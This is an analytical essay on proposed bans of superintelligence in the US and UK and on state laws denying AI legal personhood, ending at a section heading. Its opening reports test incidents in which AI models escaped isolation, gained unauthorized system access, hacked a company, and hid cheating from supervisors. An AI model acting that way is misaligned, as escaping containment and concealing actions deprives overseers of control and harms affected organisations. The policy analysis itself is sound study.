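Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel wants Britain to ban it too. A public statement from October 2025 calls for a ban that governments could lift only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely.

Sanders's office says recent incidents make the American bill necessary. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in late July that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it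 internet access. Axios adds that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and exchanged messages acknowledging they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

None of these systems was a superintelligence. The sponsors worry that companies that could not contain these models would also fail to contain much more capable ones.

### Three proposals

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, drafted Sobel's bill. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in places from the version before Parliament. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, issued the October 2025 statement, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. For the American bill, the table follows Sanders and Casar's summary.

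| | Sanders–Casar bill (US) | Sobel bill (UK) | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence means** | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
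| **Maximum penalty** | 20 years in prison; a company can face dissolution | Life in prison; for a company, £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | None |
| **How the ban could end** | Congress repeals it | Parliament repeals it | Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| **Status** | In committee in both houses | Listed for second reading on 13 November 2026 | A public appeal with no legal force |

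The American bill would permanently ban only superintelligence. Its moratorium on other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, but companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the moratorium would apply to systems whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The sponsors therefore trust regulators to learn how to handle other advanced AI, but not superintelligence.

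It is less clear where the bills draw the line between AGI and superintelligence. According to their summary, the bills would ban AGI too, but the Los Angeles Times describes the legislation unveiled on 23 September as covering AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, which might still allow companies to build AGI.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which should help its sponsors. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it if it passed.

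Sobel's bill would restrict AI well before anyone built a superintelligence. ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, each without meaningful human direction. Work designed to make a system materially better at any of these counts as facilitating superintelligence and carries the same maximum penalty. The draft also forbids automated AI research, in which an AI system shapes the design of other AI systems without a person approving each important stage. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the model's weights, the training data and the equipment destroyed.

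Some of these supporting rules would come up for regular review. At least every six months, the home secretary would have to reassess the precautions that AI developers must take, and give evidence that they restrict no more than the danger requires. An emergency order against a company would expire after six months unless the home secretary renewed it and gave Parliament the reasons. But ControlAI gave the central prohibition no end date, review clause or condition for lifting it.

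Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to Stan's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026). The government refused. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the bill twelfth of the 28 that MPs were due to consider on Friday 13 November. The bill at the top of the list stalled, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). Very few bills of this kind become law, and those as far down the list as Sobel's rarely get any debating time.

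The 2025 statement calls for a conditional ban, though it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. A draft of Sanders's data-centre bill from March (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the statement, including its conditions for lifting the ban. The summary of his September bill with Casar has no such conditions.

### The case for permanence

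Supporters of a permanent ban argue first that if a superintelligent system took control from humanity, no later law could take it back. Several employees of AI companies support the American bill for similar reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

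This is a strong reason to ban superintelligence now, but a much weaker reason to keep the ban regardless of what people learn later. Scholz himself calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Supporters also think the harm may come without a usable warning. Sobel describes an "early warning shot" and says we may not get many more. The Hugging Face attack gives him some support. People discovered what the OpenAI agents had done, but the agents had tried to hide it, and more capable agents might have succeeded.

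In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A legislature would therefore be foolish to lift a ban because a superintelligence had passed today's tests. But the institute was assessing current techniques, so supporters of a permanent ban also need to argue that future techniques won't be good enough, or that lawmakers won't wait for them.

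The claim that lawmakers won't wait is about politics. If a law let an agency lift the ban once someone had proved that superintelligence was safe, companies might have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in the agency's decision, and a government worried about a rival state would want the ban lifted. In the Sanders–Casar bill, the regulator is a cabinet department, so the president would nominate its head. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A president who thought so could nominate someone easily persuaded that superintelligence was safe.

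Competition can weaken a promise to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters of permanent bans fear that a ban would be lifted for this kind of reason, which has nothing to do with whether a system is safe.

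But a company's policy is a poor guide to what happens to a law. Anthropic could drop its pledge without the agreement of anyone who wanted to keep it. A federal ban would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the pressure that makes it hard for one company to stop alone. Some pressure would remain because the ban would not bind Chinese companies.

The supersonic ban and the Dickey Amendment have lasted for decades, but they are weak evidence of whether a ban would last if some of the world's richest companies wanted to end it. Prohibition did face strong economic pressure, and the states repealed it even though it was in the Constitution.

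The repeal of Prohibition is awkward for supporters of permanent bans because it suggests that pressure strong enough to corrupt a safety review might also be strong enough to repeal a ban. Their best answer is that repealing a ban is harder than corrupting a review. One compliant official could approve a flawed safety report, but a repeal would have to get past every veto point in Congress, in public.

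Finally, supporters argue that permanence makes promises to other countries more credible. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Hassabis, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who said in February that he was in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms. Leaders who set such conditions need to believe that their rivals will keep their word. If an American ban were due to end in 2030, Chinese laboratories might spend the intervening years preparing for the race to resume, and American companies might stockpile chips for the same reason.

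This seems right about bans with an end date. It doesn't justify refusing to set any condition for lifting a ban, because a conditional ban can also last indefinitely. A country might be more willing to join an agreement that allowed safe development one day. A promise also isn't credible just because it is permanent. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has unlimited duration, and kept running a large secret weapons programme. A rival government would probably learn more about American compliance from inspecting data centres than from the ban's lack of an end date.

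### How much wrongful lifting justifies permanence

Permanence is worth having only if it changes what later lawmakers do, and the two-period example can show by how much. A permanent ban and a revisable ban are equally strict in period one, so the difference lies in period two. Lifting the ban is rightful if the AI system is safe and wrongful if it is harmful. A permanent ban is better than a revisable one when

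P(harmful) × fall in the chance of wrongful lifting × harm > P(safe) × fall in the chance of rightful lifting × benefit.

The "fall" is how much less likely lawmakers are to lift the ban because it is permanent. The left side is the expected harm that permanence prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost because of it.

In the original example, the system had a 0.6 chance of being safe, and the harm and benefit were both 10. Suppose lawmakers would always lift a revisable ban on a safe system and never lift a permanent one. Making the ban permanent then loses an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6. It prevents an expected harm of at most 0.4 × 10 = 4, even if lawmakers would have been certain to lift the revisable ban on a harmful system, so the permanent ban can't be better.

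If the harm is 1,000 instead, permanence prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 1,000 × w, where w is the chance that lawmakers would wrongly lift the revisable ban. This is more than 6, and the permanent ban is therefore better, if w is above 1.5 percent.

Few people would trust any legislature to have less than a 1.5 percent chance of wrongly lifting the ban, especially under pressure from companies and rival states. Someone who accepted the AI Impacts median and put the probability of harm at 10 percent would favor permanence only if the chance of wrongly lifting the ban were above 9 percent. For someone who put the probability of harm at 70 percent, in the middle of the Chalmers professors' range, a chance above about 0.4 percent would be enough. So people who disagree sharply about the danger could still agree on permanence if they accepted the other numbers.

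The other numbers are biased towards permanence, though, because the harm has grown a hundredfold while the benefit is still 10. If a superintelligence were powerful enough to kill everyone, it might also be powerful enough to cure most diseases. A permanent ban would also lose that benefit in every later period. A benefit of 10 in each of 30 periods adds up to 300, if later periods count as much as earlier ones. With the harm at 1,000, the chance of wrongful lifting needed to justify permanence rises quickly:

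| Total benefit of rightful lifting | Permanence is better if the chance of wrongful lifting is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 percent |
| 100 | 15 percent |
| 300 | 45 percent |
| 700 | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100 percent |

A supporter of permanence can reply that extinction is much worse than a harm of 1,000. If the harm is a million and the benefit 300, a 0.045 percent chance of wrongly lifting the ban is enough to favor permanence. But nobody knows how to set either number, and the answer depends on their ratio. In this example, people who think the worst outcome is thousands of times as bad as the best outcome is good will prefer permanence almost regardless of how well legislatures behave, while people who think the two are roughly equal in size will never prefer it.

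The calculation also assumes that lawmakers never lift a permanent ban, but they can repeal an ordinary statute. Suppose that if the system is harmful, they would lift a revisable ban with probability 0.10 and a permanent ban with probability 0.06. If the system is safe, they would lift the revisable ban with probability 0.9 and the permanent ban with probability 0.4. With a 0.4 probability that the system is harmful and a harm of 1,000, permanence prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 16. If a safe system's benefit is 10, permanence loses an expected benefit of 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so the permanent ban is better. If the benefit is 100, the expected loss is 30 and the revisable ban is better.

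Permanence would be most useful if it stopped lawmakers from lifting a ban on bad evidence but let them lift it on good evidence. It may instead make all repeal harder. If it halves the chance of repeal for both harmful and safe systems, it is better only when repeal by lawmakers would, on average, do more harm than good. With a harm of 1,000 and a benefit of 100, this is true if lawmakers are more than 15 percent as likely to lift a ban on a harmful system as on a safe one.

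Better safety tests would make lawmakers less likely to confuse the two. If a test cut the rate of wrongly lifting the ban from 20 percent to 5 percent without delaying safe systems, the revisable ban would become the better choice at these values. Much of the case for a permanent ban therefore depends on doubting that such tests will exist or that lawmakers will respect the results.

### Definitions that catch the wrong systems

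One objection to the bills is that they would ban harmless systems. Current AI models already match people at many tasks, from translation to programming, and the summary of the American bill counts AI as superintelligence if it matches people across a broad range of "domains or tasks". A court could read this to include a medical research assistant that is incapable of overthrowing a government, and its developer might then face dissolution.

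Sobel's definition is better in one respect, because it describes the danger itself, whereas the FAA banned speed to prevent noise. But a fairly narrow system could also meet the definition. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. A prosecutor might argue that a tool able to do this could stop the government from carrying out its functions. A court could well answer that the damage to national security was not serious enough, or that people had done most of the work. Still, a law against superintelligence should not leave much doubt about whether it covers a hacking tool.

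The rules on precursor skills could cause more trouble. Suppose a British security firm trains a model to break into the networks of its clients, such as a hospital, to find weak points before criminals do. The firm would be deliberately improving the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its staff could face life in prison because ControlAI's draft specifically excludes intended benefits as a defence.

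Supporters can reply that precise definitions are easy to evade. If the law banned only systems above a certain test score, a company could train its system to score just below the limit. A broad law also gives developers a reason to stay well away from the danger, and prosecutors can decline to charge harmless researchers. These are fair arguments for some vagueness, but a company deciding whether to fund cancer research would want more assurance than prosecutors' discretion provides.

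A mistake in the definition matters more if the ban is permanent. Under the British draft, the home secretary could add precursor skills but not remove the original four, and only Parliament could change the definition of superintelligence. The draft doesn't require the law to be reviewed, so a definition that proved faulty in 2030 might still be in force in 2050. Lawmakers could make the ban permanent and still require themselves to review its wording.

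### Development abroad and the British refusal

A ban in one country may move dangerous research instead of stopping it. Under ControlAI's draft, work done entirely outside the United Kingdom is not in itself an offence, so a company could move a project from London to another country. Operating the finished system in Britain would still be illegal, but a system capable of defeating the armed forces might do damage there even if it ran abroad.

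This weakens the case for permanence as well as for the ban itself. Suppose a British ban would prevent only one in twenty of the disasters that might reach Britain, because someone else would build superintelligence in the other cases. The harm at stake then falls from 1,000 to 50. With a benefit of 10, a permanent ban is better only if the chance that a revisable ban would be wrongly lifted is above 30 percent, rather than 1.5 percent. An American ban would probably prevent more, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

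The British government made a similar argument in September against a proposed emergency "kill switch" for AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says ministers thought that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if other countries still had them. The objection also applies to Sobel's bill, though the ministers were not discussing it.

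Ministers have also given broader reasons for caution. Speaking for the government in February, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that it would legislate where necessary, but without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July a minister told the Lords about a planned bill to make regulation support growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government has not ruled out all new law. It was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

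Growth is a sensible reason to avoid burdening ordinary AI products but a bad reason to allow a system that could defeat the state, since Britain would gain nothing from being the first country to lose control of one. The government's objection is stronger against the actual draft, which would also restrict less capable systems with commercial uses. Sobel could partly answer it by dropping or narrowing the offences for improving precursor skills, though ControlAI would probably reply that it would be too late to prosecute anyone once a superintelligence existed.

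Supporters' main answer to the problem of foreign development is a treaty. ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with monitoring of computing power, inspections, enforcement and ways to induce other states to join. Ministers would have to hold international meetings on the subject at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. The draft doesn't specify how long the treaty should last or how a state could leave it. Sanders and Casar would also have the United States pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent development elsewhere.

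Others have asked for less than a permanent treaty. In January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In their letter, MPs and peers urge Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to build a coalition for a global agreement.

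Burnham wants an agreement, but not a ban. In the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 in 2027. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, telling the public about risks, letting independent experts check developers, and steering AI towards good uses. He says humans must always keep control of AI systems.

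Sobel's bill is stricter than Burnham's principle. It would forbid a system capable of defeating the armed forces even if the system always obeyed its operators, whereas Burnham's principle seems to allow such a system as long as people stayed in control. Sobel's approach is safer if nobody can tell whether a system will keep obeying, or if its operators might misuse it. Burnham's approach is better if people can reliably control a very capable system, because they could then use it for medicine and science. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so even Burnham's weaker agreement may be hard to reach.

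### Benefits lost forever

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. Humanity would survive but never develop the technology it was capable of. If that development requires superintelligence, a permanent and perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe.

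In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because civilization could last for billions of years. Together, the two papers support waiting a very long time for good evidence of safety, but not giving up superintelligence forever. A conditional ban fits this view better than a permanent ban or a short moratorium.

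People who care mainly about those alive today may see less difference between a permanent ban and a conditional one. A patient with a fatal disease gains nothing from a cure that arrives after their death, so for them a conditional ban that lasts a century is as bad as a permanent one. Either ban is worth accepting for that patient only if it prevents a large enough danger during their lifetime.

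Supporters of the bills can repeat that less capable AI could provide many of the benefits. The American bill lets regulators approve advanced systems that fall short of superintelligence, but this supports their argument only if the final definition of superintelligence is narrow.

Supporters of the ban can point out that a later Congress could repeal it if superintelligence became safe. That is true, but it weakens the argument for permanence, because lobbying or fear of China could also lead Congress to repeal it.

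## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Unlike the bills that would ban building superintelligence, these laws don't restrict what developers can build.

A company is the most familiar legal person that isn't human. A bakery company can own its ovens, sign a lease and sue a supplier. If its bread makes a customer ill, the customer can sue the company but usually can't take the shareholders' houses. Lawmakers treat a company as a person because this is useful. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains that people can pool their money in a company, and that anyone it injures has somebody to sue.

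A company is a legal person but can't vote, so a legal person doesn't need every right that a human being has. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so almost anything could become one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to pay damages, so a legislature could let an AI system hold money without letting it vote. The bundle theory is more useful for thinking about AI because it draws attention to which rights a system would get.

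### What the statutes and bills say

| State | What the text does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho** | Forbids granting personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| **North Dakota** | Excludes AI from the word "person" in the state code | Law since April 2023 |
| **Utah** | Forbids courts, the legislature and local councils to grant or recognize AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| **Tennessee** | Excludes AI and all machines from the word "person" in the state code | In force since April 2026 |
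| **Oklahoma** | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, not enacted |
| **Ohio** | Would deny AI personhood and declare AI nonsentient | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| **Missouri** | Would do the same as Ohio's bill | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| **Wisconsin** | Would deny AI all legal rights and duties and declare that it is not conscious | Introduced, not enacted |

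Sources disagree about how many states to count. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine with laws or bills, and describes Tennessee's as pending, although it is now law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve, and reports that four of them have banned AI personhood. Liebman includes Idaho and Utah but not North Dakota, and the legal texts support his count.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) prohibits AI personhood outright but exempts companies and other bodies that the state already recognized. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is stricter because it explicitly covers courts and rules out both the rights of a human being and those of a company. Its list of things that can't be persons also includes weather and plants. The Regulatory Review found the same list in bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri.

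North Dakota's legislators also considered a prohibition but removed it. The version they passed, *House Bill No. 1361* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2023), only defines "person", and the state code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows exceptions to its definitions when the context requires them. Tennessee's law is also only a definition. These definitions govern how judges read statutes that use the word "person", but they probably wouldn't stop a judge from recognizing some limited status for AI in an area of law that judges have developed themselves. The other two of the four states have gone further and banned AI personhood.

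Two of the bills have made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed Ohio's as still in committee, even though its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs that committee. Oklahoma's seems to have died. It was waiting for a floor vote on 21 April, according to Legilist's *HB 3546*, but in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had adopted almost no AI rules and that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to revive some of his ideas.

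### Withholding a status and declaring a fact

None of the four enacted laws mentions consciousness, but the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin do. The Ohio bill, as quoted in the online commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. The Missouri House of Representatives' summary of the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has nearly the same wording.

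Legal personhood exists only where the law creates it, so a legislature that withholds it may be unwise but can't be wrong about a fact. But a legislature such as Ohio's can't determine by vote whether an AI system is sentient.

Lawmakers sometimes declare facts for legal purposes. The Regulatory Review points out that legal definitions of death work well because they rest on broad scientific agreement. When Congress declared in 1933 that 3.2 percent beer was not intoxicating, the claim had less scientific support, but drinkers could check it themselves. Claims about AI consciousness have neither broad scientific agreement nor a way for people to check them.

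Claggett told the Ohio Capital Journal, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that he was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". A defender of the bill might make the narrower claim that it only decides how Ohio law will treat AI, whatever AI is really like.

The declaration is also unnecessary. A state can deny AI personhood without taking any view on what AI systems experience, since the law already treats companies as persons and denies that status to many sentient animals. The declaration would mainly affect other laws. If Ohio later outlawed cruelty to sentient beings, for example, the declaration would exclude every AI system from protection, including those built after legislators voted for it.

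Tennessee avoided a similar problem by narrowing its bill. The original version also excluded AI from the definition of "life", which it based on growth, reproduction and other biological traits. Legilist's *SB 837* reports that the Senate replaced these provisions with one sentence about the word "person". The law firm Orrick still describes the longer version in its list of AI laws, which makes Tennessee's law look broader than it is.

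### Why legislators want these laws

Maynard told SAN that he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Claggett wants courts to hold the human who did wrong responsible, rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind".

Kalantry gives a legal argument for this worry. If an AI system were a legal person, like a company, its developers might get the protection from liability that shareholders have. Someone hit by a self-driving car could then sue only the car's software, which owns nothing. A law could require the developer to buy liability insurance for the software, but the coverage might be too small, since nobody knows how much harm AI can do. Courts could also hold the developer liable, but they rarely do this to company owners.

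This is a good reason not to give AI systems limited liability. It is a weaker reason for a law like Idaho's, because AI systems were not legal persons before the law passed, and a company could not escape a lawsuit by claiming that they were. A company could more realistically argue that the AI acted on its own and nobody at the company was careless, and Idaho's law doesn't prevent that defence. Kalantry reports that California has forbidden it directly, without needing to settle whether AI could ever be a person.

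Ohio's bill goes further than Idaho's law, because it would also make the user or developer responsible for any harm an AI system causes. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised this part for closing a loophole. TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, called it "an existential risk" for developers and complained that the bill's definition of AI might cover any rules-based software. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, thinks the bill is commendable but says the definition would include spellcheckers. TechNet's reported objections suggest that AI companies care more about liability than about whether their software is a person.

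Some sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett appeals to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard cites the Declaration of Independence and argues that people's rights come from their Creator. Someone who believes this has a coherent reason to want a permanent law, since on this view no discovery about AI could change whether it should be a legal person.

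But the religious argument isn't enough to support the sponsors' position, because the same states treat companies as persons, and companies don't bear God's image either. Kalantry makes a similar objection to legislators in Idaho and Utah, who she says equate persons with genetic human beings and then make an exception for companies. The sponsors could reply that there are always humans behind a company. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests on accountability rather than on religious grounds.

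In Tennessee, the sponsors also mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots (Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026)). The danger is serious, but a teenager's attachment to a chatbot doesn't depend on how the state code defines "person". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all these bills, recommends restricting children's access to chatbots instead.

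The earliest laws had less to do with AI. Liebman recounts that Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Washington's bill followed a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights.

Nichols later gave a more serious reason for legislating early. She told Bloomberg Law (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) that it would be very hard to switch back "once the monster becomes the master". If AI systems used their rights to become powerful, people might be unable to take them away. On this view, granting personhood is the irreversible step, so option value favours withholding it.

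### Whether AI agents should own property

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer. According to AI Frontiers, they reason that if an AI agent (a system that pursues goals over many steps without close supervision) harms someone and no human was careless, there may be nobody to hold liable under present law. If the agent could own property, a court could fine it. An agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of a fine might keep it within the law, whether or not it could feel anything.

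A fine deters an agent that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × whatever the court can take > gain from breaking the law.

A court can't take more than an agent owns. Suppose an agent could gain $20,000 by breaking a contract, with a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it owns $10,000, it expects to lose at most $5,000, so it breaks the contract. A fine can deter it only if it owns more than $40,000. Fines can't deter an agent that owns nothing, which supports Salib and Goldstein's argument.

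The same calculation supports their critics. An agent that could gain $1 billion by breaking the law would need to own more than $2 billion before a fine could deter it, and an AI system with $2 billion could do a great deal of damage legally. AI Frontiers acknowledges that an AI system might use property, contracts and control of companies to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, but adds that a powerful enough system might do this without legal rights. That is possible, but a system that had to steal, or to trick someone into lending it a bank account, would be easier to stop than one with a legal right to its money.

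Courts could use other penalties, such as cutting off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power, as AI Frontiers suggests. But if a company runs the system, a court can already order the company to switch it off without treating the AI as a legal person. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be most useful for agents that no company controls, but these are also the hardest to fine, because they might hide their money or move to another country. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents would respond to fines as people and companies do.

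Kalantry's objection about victims is easier to answer. A legislature could let an AI agent own money and still make its developer pay whatever the agent couldn't, giving victims two possible sources of compensation. This would remove the danger that companies would use their software to avoid liability, but not the danger that AI systems would become rich.

AI Frontiers and Kalantry both oppose legal personhood for today's AI systems. The case for granting it later depends on how AI agents behave once they own things. AI Frontiers proposes testing this in small trials, such as a company run entirely by AI agents. Such a trial might be lawful even in states that deny personhood to AI, because the company would be the legal person.

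This possibility is also a gap in the laws. If company law permits it, an AI system could run a company that owned property and signed contracts, and so have most of the powers that the legislators wanted to deny it. In a 2024 article mentioned by Liebman, Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of companies run by AI. Ohio's bill would close the gap by barring AI from decision-making roles in companies, but it might also stop a shop from letting software set its prices.

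### Whether the laws close the question permanently

A later legislature can repeal any state law that denies AI legal personhood, including Utah's, even though that law names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood to AI. Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, nevertheless claims in his Regulatory Review article that every such law permanently closes the question of AI personhood.

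Laws like Utah's immediately stop judges from developing the law case by case. Suppose that in 2035 an AI agent with no human owner runs a small translation business, and a customer refuses to pay. In a state without such a law, a judge could let the agent sue for that bill and leave every other question about its status open. A later judge might decide whether it could also be sued. In Utah, the first judge would probably have to dismiss the case. American courts have extended companies' rights this way, and SAN traces companies' constitutional protection to an 1886 railroad case.

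So far the loss is small. According to Kalantry, no court has recognized an AI system as a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality. The loss would grow if independent AI agents became common, because judges would then hear disputes that legislators had not anticipated.

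There is also a reasonable case for taking the decision away from judges. If AI personhood could help machines gain power over people, voters might want elected legislators to decide on it openly, rather than have judges establish it gradually in lawsuits over unpaid bills. Utah's law leaves the decision to the legislature. Its supporters could add that, unlike a judge, who can only decide the case at hand, a legislature can design a limited status with safeguards.

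This defence assumes that legislators would return to the subject if circumstances changed, but the votes give them little reason to. North Dakota's law passed by 85 to 5 and 47 to 0, and Tennessee's House approved its bill by 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports almost no organized opposition to any of these laws. Maynard told HPPR that he gets only eight bills a year and has to choose them carefully. A legislator in that position is unlikely to use one to repeal a law that most voters have forgotten.

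A state law that denies AI legal personhood binds only that state. Idaho and Utah can watch what happens if another state lets AI agents own property, and can change their own laws if it goes well. Congress could also create a federal legal status for AI. These state laws would be much closer to a permanent ban if every state adopted them, because no state could then try an alternative that the others might learn from.

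### A sunset, a review trigger and narrower bans

Rost's first proposal, a ten-year sunset, would carry little risk here, even for someone who fears AI personhood. If Utah's law expired by accident, AI systems still wouldn't be legal persons. Judges would only regain the power to consider the question, and the legislature could pass the law again before many of them had used it. The accidental expiry of a ban on superintelligence would be more dangerous, because a company could start building the next day. It is less certain that legislators would use the sunset to reconsider the law, given how routinely Congress renewed the Dickey Amendment.

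Rost also proposes requiring the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states has materially changed. This would allow a discovery in 2029 to prompt a review before a fixed date in 2036. But the proposal doesn't require the National Academies to study the question, and scientists who accept different theories of consciousness may never agree that a material change has occurred.

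The trigger is also based on the wrong evidence for company-like personhood. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious, so the practical case for letting them own property could become strong without any change in the science of consciousness. A better trigger would also include practical signs. For example, the legislature might have to review the law once courts had dismissed a certain number of claims because no human or company was responsible for what an AI agent did.

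AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans to broad ones with review clauses. Instead of denying AI systems every right, a state could forbid them to marry, vote, or use bank accounts and the stock market. The benefits lost would differ considerably among these three bans.

The ban on voting is the easiest to justify. A company could make a million copies of an AI system, and if each had a vote, the company could outvote a city. AI Frontiers suggests that letting AI systems vote might teach them to respect democracy, but that benefit is too speculative to justify the loss of fair elections.

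A ban on marriage to an AI would take nothing away from anyone, because no jurisdiction recognizes such marriages. Supporters of Ohio's bill point out that a spouse can make medical and financial decisions for their partner. A state could instead forbid AI systems to make those decisions, which would address the danger directly and apply to unmarried people too.

The ban on bank accounts is harder to assess. It would make it more difficult for AI systems to accumulate wealth, but it would also remove much of what Salib and Goldstein hope to gain, because a court can't easily fine an agent that has no money. A cap on an agent's assets might be a better compromise, though fines would then be too small to deter the most profitable crimes. AI systems could also evade either rule by running companies that have their own accounts.

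Narrow bans also require legislators to think of each dangerous right in advance, and a judge might recognize one they left out. A broad ban with a sunset clause avoids this problem because it denies every right at first and lets the legislature add back the useful ones. It seems better for someone who mainly fears that AI will gain power, while narrow bans suit someone who mainly wants to learn whether AI agents can be held accountable for what they do.

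## Mistakes about AI moral status and which of them can be corrected

A state that denies AI systems legal personhood is mostly deciding who pays when they do harm, but it could also wrong any systems that have moral status. Legislators might treat a being that can suffer as a mere object, or give rights to an object that has no interests. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that either mistake could do grave harm, so legislators can't just err on the side of caution.

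### What a later law can repair

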